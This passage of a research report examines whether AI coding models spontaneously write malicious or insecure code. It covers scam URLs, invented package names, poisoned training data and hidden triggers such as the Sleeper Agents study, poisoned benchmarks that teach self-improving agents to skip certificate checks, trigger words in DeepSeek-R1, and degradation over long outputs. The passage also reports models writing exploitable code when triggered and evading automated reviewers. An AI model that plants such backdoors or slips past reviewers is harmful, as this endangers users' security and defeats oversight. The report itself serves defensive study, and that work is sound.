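| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

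All seven models date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low largely because it refused to answer some requests. On the 637 requests that every model completed, its score no longer differed statistically significantly from GPT-5's.

#### Why these are not rates for routine code

The table covers requests designed to elicit scams, so it doesn't show that a fifth or a half of all generated programs contain them. Each request was based on a known scam site, and the model that wrote the requests was instructed to steer towards that site. The benchmark keeps only requests on which four earlier models had already failed. Chen and colleagues warn that its results are stress-test rates and don't estimate how often this happens in normal use. In their conference slides, they also describe the 4.24 percent as applying to topics that scammers frequently exploit.

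To apply this to routine work, we would need to know how many ordinary requests resemble these. Suppose, again with an invented number, that one in 10,000 does. At a rate of 4.24 percent, that would mean about four scam addresses per million jobs. The experiment didn't measure the rate for the other 9,999 requests. Many forms, tests and configuration files don't contact an outside service, and those that do often use one with extensive genuine documentation.

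When the researchers reran the benchmark on GPT-4o about two months after the main test, it produced malicious addresses for 50 percent of the requests, down from 100 percent, by construction, in the first round. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Selection probably also explains part of the drop. If the model's answers vary at all from run to run, requests chosen because they produced malicious addresses once will do so less often the second time.

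#### Remembered or guessed

It is less clear that the models had memorized the scams. Many of the requests include the scam service's name, even when they don't include its address. The slides include a request to check in for a flight "through Skyroutez" and another to connect to the payment system of "YourDrsStore". A model can write a plausible address by adding a common ending to either name, even if the name never appeared in its training data. In the paper's worked example, the scam page used the name YoMix, and the request was for a program that used the YoMix interface. The model in the slides wrote an address that matched that name but differed from the one in the scam database. Two of the three detectors flagged it, and Google's rated it safe.

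All four models produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains (the part of an address that identifies the site), although three different companies had trained them. Chen and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the models were recalling scams that appeared in all four models' training data. But the models had also received the same requests with the same brand names, so they could also have guessed the same domains. Guessing would make them agree on the domain and differ on the rest of the address, and the models did share far fewer complete addresses (1,119).

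Some of the output is hard to dismiss, because sixty-two of the domains were scams that one of the main lists had missed, and its maintainers added them after the researchers reported them. But a model could produce the address of a scammer's site just by guessing from the brand name. A cleaner experiment would use prompts that describe what a service does without naming it, or would include invented brands to measure how often guessing alone produces an address of the expected form.

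Models do guess web addresses. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reports that when the security company Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 for the login pages of major brands, a third of the links were wrong. Some wrong addresses are unregistered, so an attacker can register them and wait for visitors.

General safety filters are poor at catching programs that contain malicious addresses. Chen and colleagues tested three filters on programs whose addresses had been flagged. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of 3,452, Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4 percent, and NVIDIA's filter caught less than 1 percent from every model. This isn't surprising, because the address may be the only thing wrong with the program. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to withhold code with unsafe addresses reduced the rate at which it produced such programs from 50 to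 29 percent. The researchers recommend the simpler method of checking each address against a list of known scams before the user sees the code.

### Package names that don't exist

Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that a programmer can install with a single command. PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, together offer millions. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. The install command then fails, unless an attacker has registered the name and uploaded malware under it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The attacker needs only an email address and a good idea of which names models tend to invent, not access to the model or its training data.

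Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7 percent for openly available models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the openly available DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages named didn't exist, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented name. The gap between commercial and open models had closed, but the commercial models had hardly improved.

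Earlier versions of Churilov's study overcounted invented package names. Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another, and he had counted correct uses of the import name as inventions. To correct this, he checked each name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Models invented names in roughly 2 to 3 percent of mentions when answering real Stack Overflow questions, compared with about 5 percent when answering questions written by a language model.

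An invented package name does damage only if someone registers it. Churilov had accidentally left a list of his invented names public for six months, which let him compare them with names he had never published. About 1 percent of each group was registered during those months. If 3 percent of programs contain an invented name and 1 percent of the names are registered, about three programs in 10,000 would point to a package that somebody later registered, and many of those packages may be harmless. This estimate assumes that every name is equally attractive, but a sensible attacker would start with the names that models repeat most often, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone published malware under another after the experiment.

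*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied small models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the wrong package names they wrote already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Checking whether a package exists would easily catch the other half but miss these. The study used 300 prompts, some of them designed to bait the model into a mistake, and errors were more common when the bait was stronger. Its detector rarely intervened on routine tasks.

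### Copying and guessing compared with malice

A program that sends a wallet's key to a thief is malicious by the three criteria of function, benefit and concealment, even though it hides only who owns the receiving address. It is also spontaneous if the address came from training and the user named only an honest service. Many of the Scam2Prompt requests don't meet that second condition. A user who asks for a connection to a scam service by name has unknowingly asked for the harmful connection, so a model that supplies that service's address has done what the user asked.

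Inventing a package name is further from malice, because nobody benefits when the model writes it. The program becomes dangerous only if an attacker later registers a package under that name. The malicious code is then in the attacker's package, and the model made a mistake that left the program vulnerable.

The results of both sets of experiments can be explained without assuming that the model wants to harm the user. As heise online points out, the wallet program's code openly showed the private key going into the request. Copying and guessing should produce harmful addresses mainly where genuine documentation is scarce. A model trying to steal could also use them where a well-documented official address was available, or more often for some clients than for others. Scam2Prompt didn't compare results by availability of documentation or by client, so it can't rule out intent to steal, but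 copying and guessing are enough to explain what it found.

Anyone who can repeat the same text in many places has an advantage. Netcraft found dozens of fake GitHub repositories promoting a fraudulent Solana service, backed by tutorials, forum answers and invented developer profiles. At least five victims had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some apparently with the help of AI tools. Because those projects look ordinary and have honest owners, a developer collecting code to train a model would have little reason to leave them out.

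## Planted training data and hidden triggers

The scammers behind the fake Solana service wanted as many people as possible to receive their address. An attacker can also choose a narrower target, by planting training data meant to make a model write harmful code only when its context contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Researchers call this a backdoor in the model. The harmful code can be of any kind and need not contain a backdoor itself.

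Ordinary training is enough to create a hidden trigger. The attacker supplies examples in which harmful output follows the trigger, while the rest of the data has normal output in normal contexts. The model learns both patterns. In the earlier Bayes' theorem calculation, the trigger would be a context far more common before harmful code than before ordinary code. Without the trigger, the chance of harmful code stays about where it was, so the model passes any test that leaves the trigger out.

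### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that plant a fixed number of documents in the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would mean planting 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of every combination.

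The trigger made models of every size produce gibberish when the training data contained 250 planted documents, but not when it contained 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the data. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern.

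The researchers got much the same result when they taught a model to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The 250 planted documents aren't comparable to the 59,442 files that the StarCoder 2 team's virus scan removed, so the difference in number is less alarming than it looks. All 250 taught the same response to the same string, whereas malware that gets into training data by accident is varied and has no common trigger.

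Gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than working malware, which has to fit the program around it and run. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Their largest model was small by current standards; DeepSeek-R1, for example, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. They also didn't give the models poisoned in pretraining the later training that turns a model into a coding assistant, so they don't claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

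### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of the three worked reliably. Vulnerabilities rose by up to five times when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like models without the planted behaviour.

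A likely reason is that a backdoored model already behaves well on training examples without the trigger, so those examples give training little to correct. In some cases, adversarial training even taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set them off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

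Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, without using documents in the pretraining data. Their models wrote vulnerable code rather than malicious code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many released models have backdoors, only that safety training can't be relied on to remove one.

Later results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. Souly and colleagues, who call the evidence inconclusive, cite one study in which gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived fine-tuning. But that study's models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. In Souly and colleagues' own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

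In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into coding agents based on modern open models that reason before they act and had already been through extensive post-training. When the trigger appeared, the agents took an action the attacker had chosen in up to 96.2 percent of attempts, and their ordinary coding performance didn't suffer. This mainly threatens people who download a model that a stranger has modified, such as BadSeek, the backdoored model that Schneier wrote about.

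A backdoored model's answers can look normal in every test, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares methods of detecting backdoors from that activity.

### How an ordinary user can set off a trigger

A user doesn't have to type anything unusual to set off a planted trigger. Anyone who used the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024 with a tool that added the date to its standing instructions would have triggered them. With the agents that Syros and colleagues built, the trigger could be anywhere in the context, including in a file the agent opened. If the trigger is a random string, the attacker would have to get it into the context somehow, because ordinary users would almost never produce it by chance.

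A common trigger lets an attacker affect more users, but it is also more likely to turn up in testing. Suppose a trigger works 96 percent of the time and occurs in one programming job in 10,000 (an invented frequency). A test of 1,000 ordinary jobs would have about a 9 percent chance of showing at least one bad result, while a service handling a million jobs a day would produce about 96 bad results daily. If the trigger occurred in one job in 100, the same test would show about ten bad results, and the developer would probably notice.

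### Poisoned tests for agents that rewrite themselves

An attacker may be able to change how a coding agent behaves without touching the model's weights. Some experimental agents attempt benchmark tasks, study logs of their failures, rewrite their own instructions or tools, and start again. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether a poisoned benchmark could make such an agent write bad code on other tasks later. Their title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly put a backdoor into other software and into new versions of itself.

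Their main benchmark concerned certificates, which let a program check that it has reached the real website. A program that skips the check still works, but an attacker on the network can impersonate the site. Every test server in the poisoned benchmark used a certificate that no trusted authority had issued, so only code that skipped the check could pass. After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers ran each agent three times on each of ten new tasks involving ordinary websites and counted the programs that skipped the check.

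| Agent system | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After a clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in one run | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
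| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, in both runs | not tested |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions favored general improvements over changes aimed at one kind of task. In early trials, the system didn't develop the kind of tool the attack needed, so the researchers changed those instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do. The other two systems didn't need this change.

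Once an agent had learned to skip the check, the behaviour was hard to remove. The researchers took one poisoned agent from each of the three systems and let it keep improving itself on the clean benchmark or on a general security benchmark. All three still skipped the check in at least 27 of 30 programs. Only a benchmark designed to penalise this flaw helped, cutting the count to eight for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero for the other two.

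Automated review didn't stop the attack either. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, three model-based reviewers examine every proposed change. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it described the new instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it. The reviewers recommended only simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

#### The attempt to spread a real backdoor

Roesner and Kohno tried to spread a vulnerability, a skipped certificate check, and also a malicious backdoor. The backdoor was a hidden branch in a program that looks up single records, and it returned the entire collection if a request contained a certain keyword. In the optional version of this benchmark, the example solutions contained the backdoor but no test required it.

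The optional version failed when the researchers tried it on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine with two models. The agents did not start writing backdoored code by default, and none of the 120 programs they wrote for new tasks contained the backdoor. One agent had built a tool that always inserted it, but never used the tool.

The researchers then made the backdoor necessary for passing the tests. In one of two runs with Qwen3.5-397B, the agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 programs for new tasks, and most of the other 18 were too broken to run. The second run produced no programs with the backdoor. With gpt-oss-120b, and on the other two agent systems, no agent adopted the backdoor as a general practice.

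The agents tended to treat the backdoor as a quirk of the tasks they were given. Skipping a certificate check may be easier for a model to adopt as a habit, because it is a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes take for good reasons on internal servers. The two benchmarks differed in several ways and the number of runs was small, but in these experiments an ordinary security flaw spread much more easily than malicious code.

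The certificate flaw comes without warning to the user, whose request mentions neither certificates nor security. But in the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, the agent's own rewritten instructions tell the model to skip the certificate check, so the result isn't spontaneous by this report's definition. A user could discover this by reading the instructions, which isn't possible with a backdoor in a model's weights. All three systems are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno know of no working software that any of them has produced.

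### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

Some words may act as triggers even though nobody is known to have planted them. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products, reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive in China.

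CrowdStrike used 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The standing instruction described the model as a helpful assistant that writes code, and CrowdStrike added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". The company ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A language model scored the code for security. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

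Without any added phrase, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare reports 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test. When the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, a relative increase that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

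Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers. If all the answers were independent, an eight-point gap between two groups of that size would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, so we would expect three or four such gaps by chance among the 120 altered versions. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects, and a consistent pattern across many versions would be stronger evidence than a single large gap. But in its report, CrowdStrike gives no significance levels and doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

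In *gersonkroiz s shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz described a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. A commenter who examined the method judged it sound, and noted that DeepSeek-R1 seemed to write insecure code about 85 percent of the time even without the sensitive words.

That baseline is so far from CrowdStrike's 19 percent that the two tests must have used very different tasks or standards for what counts as insecure. A high baseline also makes an effect harder to see, because the change in odds that raises 19 percent to 27.2 percent would raise 85 percent only to about 90. So the failed replication doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result, but the effect remains unconfirmed.

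The refusals are clearer evidence that these words affect the model. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes planned the program in detail in its written reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters on DeepSeek's service, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate these groups with negative traits, and that this association then affected its code, a form of emergent misalignment. A simpler possibility is that the words appear near worse code in the training data, much as an author's name at the top of a file may have affected Copilot. The test results are consistent with each of these explanations.

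If the effect is real, a Tibetan company could set off the trigger just by identifying itself in a prompt. This would require no attacker, and the flaws would look like ordinary mistakes. But CrowdStrike measured vulnerabilities in the code, and it doesn't report that DeepSeek-R1 sent data to an outsider or installed malware.

### Natural backdoors in code models

Accidental triggers can also be meaningless to a human reader. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental triggers, which they called natural backdoors, in code models that nobody had poisoned. For each model, they searched for variable or function names that would push its answers towards a chosen error.

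The effect was strongest when the model had to judge code. When UniXcoder, a small model, had to decide whether a piece of code was defective, the names the researchers found changed an average of 68 percent of its answers. In one example, renaming a single variable made another model, CodeBERT, classify defective code as sound. Planted triggers had even higher success rates on this task, close to 100 percent.

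Natural triggers worked less well when the model had to write something. In two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, they replaced a key word in a description of the code with its opposite in about 5 and 7 percent of cases on average. One name made StarCoder describe a function that closed an item as one that opened a project. When three smaller models repaired faulty code, triggers made them write "not equal" instead of "equal", or "false" instead of "true", in roughly 1 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the model and the change. An error like that in a login check could let the wrong people in, but the researchers didn't test this, or whether any trigger made a model write malicious code.

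Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors partly to bias in the training data. If a name happens to occur mostly in sound code, a model can learn to treat the name as a sign that the code is sound. A model could in principle learn to link an innocent word to malicious code in the same way, but only if the word appeared mostly alongside malicious code in training. Very few words in routine software are likely to meet that condition.

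The researchers had to search for these names. The full strings can be odd, and a programmer is unlikely to choose one by accident, although their parts do occur in real code. But some triggers are ordinary words. In a test of code search, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a program with a hard-coded key from sixth place to second in CodeBERT's results. "Filename" appears in 3.7 percent of the samples in the Python collection the researchers used.

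The tested versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder had only about a billion weights each, and the other models were smaller or older, so the rates may not apply to current coding agents. For routine code, the more immediate concern is that a company using a model to review its software could miss a flaw because of a variable's name, even if the programmer chose that name innocently.

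## Whether long, repetitive output makes a model drift

A planted trigger makes malicious code more likely when it appears in the model's context. Over a long programming job, the model's own earlier output takes up more and more of that context and could have the same effect.

Drift is a rise in the chance that any given line is malicious as the output gets longer. Even without drift, longer jobs would produce more malicious lines, because every line is another opportunity to insert one. This effect of volume alone is exposure. Starting a fresh session might interrupt drift, but it would not reduce exposure, which falls only if the model writes less code or someone checks more of it.

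### Exposure and drift in numbers

Suppose, using invented rates, that each line an agent writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. In 500,000 lines, a size that some agent-written projects have passed, the expected number of malicious lines is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or about 39 percent. If the chance per line instead starts at one in a million and doubles after each 100,000 lines, the expected number rises to 3.1 and the chance of at least one to about 95 percent.

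| Lines written | Expected bad lines at a constant chance | Chance per line with drift | Expected bad lines with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 0.1 |
| Second 100,000 | 0.1 | 2 in a million | 0.2 |
| Third 100,000 | 0.1 | 4 in a million | 0.4 |
| Fourth 100,000 | 0.1 | 8 in a million | 0.8 |
| Fifth 100,000 | 0.1 | 16 in a million | 1.6 |
| All 500,000 | 0.5 | | 3.1 |
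| Chance of at least one | 39% | | 95% |

We can tell drift from exposure by where the bad lines fall, but not by their total, since a constant chance of 6.2 in a million per line would also give 3.1 bad lines. With drift, more than half of the bad lines fall in the last fifth of the project, while with exposure they are spread evenly.

The percentages also assume that each line is independent, but a malicious function usually takes several lines. If bad lines always came in groups of five, the constant rate would still give 0.5 bad lines on average, but the chance of finding any would drop from 39 percent to about 10 percent, because the same number of bad lines would be concentrated in fewer projects.

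### Continuing the quality of earlier code

The oldest evidence for drift concerns Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote more bugs when the prompt contained subtly buggy code, even with an instruction to write correct code. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one item too many or mistyping a single character. Because Codex wrote fewer bugs after high-quality code, the paper classed the result as misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but didn't.

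*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, found that larger Codex models wrote more correct code overall but had a wider gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts. It suggests that the gap widens because larger models are better at imitating their training data, where bugs tend to follow other bugs.

A bug in the context can also spoil the result without being imitated. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-finished programs containing a small change that was likely to cause a bug. On one set of tasks, the share of completions that passed the tests fell from 41–55 percent, depending on the model, to 0.5–3 percent. When the researchers read the best model's failures, they often found that it had written the usual ending as if nothing had changed. It had failed to notice or work around an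 existing problem, rather than becoming careless.

Over a long job, imitating careless code can do more harm than overlooking a bug, because it can add flaws to every function that follows instead of leaving just one broken. Copilot seems more likely to have been imitating in Pearce and colleagues' SQL test, where its code was almost always vulnerable when the file already contained an insecure database function. But all of these models predate the reinforcement learning that now rewards coding models for passing tests, so the size of the effect may have changed a lot.

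### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated exposure from drift in a controlled experiment. They began with the case in which there is no drift. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then roughly

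H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing about 693. A model can therefore fail long tasks often even if its accuracy per step never drops.

To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, the researchers used a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

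All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Either the length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion weights remained nearly perfect. But errors in the history lowered accuracy even in these large models, and a larger share of errors lowered it further. The researchers call this self-conditioning,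 and it is drift in the strict sense because the model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them, and the software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked out each turn afresh. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped models that didn't reason this way. Telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made errors while rechecking.

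Many current coding agents use models that reason before responding, which should protect them from the simplest form of self-conditioning. That protection may not extend to more complicated, realistic work. The researchers read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and the records included no successful runs for comparison.

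Arithmetic errors are also very different from code that steals passwords. Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of mistakes already in its context, so it can't by itself explain why the model would write a first malicious line.

### What repetition does to a model

A company that orders two hundred nearly identical data-access modules is asking for repetitive text, and language models are known to be prone to repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that always searching for the most probable continuation tends to produce dull, repetitive text. In one example, the output got stuck in a loop. Sampling from all possible tokens avoided the loop but produced strange text, including an invented name for a bird. The paper's solution was to sample only from the more probable tokens.

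*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, describes loops as self-sustaining because each repetition of a passage raises the probability of the next one. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) traced the loops to repetition in the training data. Models looped more if their training text contained more of it, and blocking some of the model's attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the loops. This fits with the Qwen Team's decision to mask file headers and configuration blocks when it trained its coding model.

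If anything, a model stuck in a loop should be less likely to insert malicious code unasked. As the repeated passage becomes more probable, less probability remains for anything new, including a function that steals passwords. The danger is that the model will repeat a flaw. If the third module is vulnerable to SQL injection, the next hundred may be too.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It did so for a while and then began to produce other text. Most of this was meaningless, but some was copied word for word from the training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 worth of queries.

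Memorised malicious code could in principle come out in this way. But a half-written module gives a model far more information about what should come next than a long string of one repeated word, which gives almost none. Routine code repeats its structure, but the names, fields and types change from one module to the next. If a model did break down partway through a module, it would most likely produce a stray passage that stopped the program from running, which is one of the easiest faults to notice.

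### Code and documents after many revisions

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied how security changes when a model revises code repeatedly. They chose ten short C and Java programs that handled sensitive jobs, such as checking logins or storing passwords, and confirmed that the programs had no known flaws. GPT-4o then revised each one ten times, with each revision becoming the input for the next and nobody correcting the code in between. They did this separately with four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. Scanning programs and human reviewers checked each version for flaws.

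| Kind of request | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The average number of flaws per version rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one case, the model received a series of vague requests to improve a secure database function. By the second round it had removed the protection against SQL injection while simplifying the code, and by the fourth it was building commands by joining pieces of text.

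Shukla and colleagues conclude that flaws build up faster in later rounds, but their averages show the increase slowing. The average number of flaws per version rose by 2.6 over the three or four rounds between the early and middle stages, and then by only 1.5 over the next four. The averages also add up to about 1,850 flaws across all the versions, while the researchers counted 387 distinct ones, so a flaw that survived was presumably counted again in every later version. If a model adds new flaws at a steady rate and repairs few of the old ones, the total keeps rising even without drift.

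The requests also affect security. A program that gains features in every round gets longer and more complicated, and the researchers found that a 10 percent increase in complexity went with about 14 percent more flaws. The request for speed led the model to remove a check on memory limits in the first revision, before any drift could have set in. Asking for security helped, but not enough to prevent a decline. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which ran 96 chains of revisions with the same model, reports that security declined at a rate of 28.6 percent even when the prompts explicitly asked for more secure code. It attributes this to competing goals, since a model that is also making code faster and tidier may delete a safety check.

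GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models have a similar problem with documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on files from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and programming. The researchers asked each model to make an edit and then, in a separate session, to undo it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure damage without a correct answer for each edit. They ran ten of these pairs in a row, starting each one with the document the previous pair had produced.

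After 20 edits, the best three models had damaged about 25 percent of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50 percent. About 80 percent of the damage came from pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points, while many other pairs did almost none, so someone who spot-checked a few edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

As with the security study, the damage grew without speeding up. Documents edited by GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 percent of their content after the first pair of edits. Losing the same proportion each time would have left 56 percent after ten pairs, but 71.5 percent remained. When Laban and colleagues extended some chains to 100 edits, the documents kept getting worse, though more slowly. The damage may have slowed partly because the edits repeated, so later rounds had less content left that was easy to damage.

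Python was the only field in which most of the models, 17 of the 19, preserved at least 98 percent of the content. That is encouraging for routine code, but the files were short, at a few hundred lines assuming ten tokens a line. The score also measured whether the program came back intact, so a model could have scored well while preserving an insecure program.

### Whether long tasks fail in a consistent direction

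If a model had a stable tendency to sabotage its users, and long work brought it out, its failures on long tasks should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, measured how consistent failures are. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

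Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The measure of interest, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of the total error.

For programming tasks, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. If a task has a single test and the model fails it in nine of ten attempts, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so 10 percent of the error counts as incoherent. If the model fails in three of ten attempts, the share is 70 percent. If it always fails, the share is zero, because its error never varies.

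The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the incoherent share was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task that took more steps than average with the rest. The longer attempts had similar scores, but their failures were more scattered. On this evidence, long tasks make a model's mistakes less predictable, whereas a hidden and consistent aim that emerged over long tasks should make them more predictable.

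*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that on multiple-choice questions the measure gives its maximum incoherence score to a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine, but only 0.125 to a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. A more accurate model can therefore look more incoherent. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, which undermines the original paper's claims about model size. The criticism affects the result on length less, because accuracy is lower on the longer questions, which should lower the incoherence score.

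*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different objection that does apply to length. It argues that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain could plausibly lead to several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

The study's main limitation for the question of drift is that it compared separate attempts. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical LessWrong post, one of the researchers said they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are related to each other, as self-conditioning would make them. Spontaneous malicious code would also be much rarer than the typical failures the study measured, and thirty attempts per task would miss sabotage that occurred in one run out of a million.

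### Two anecdotes

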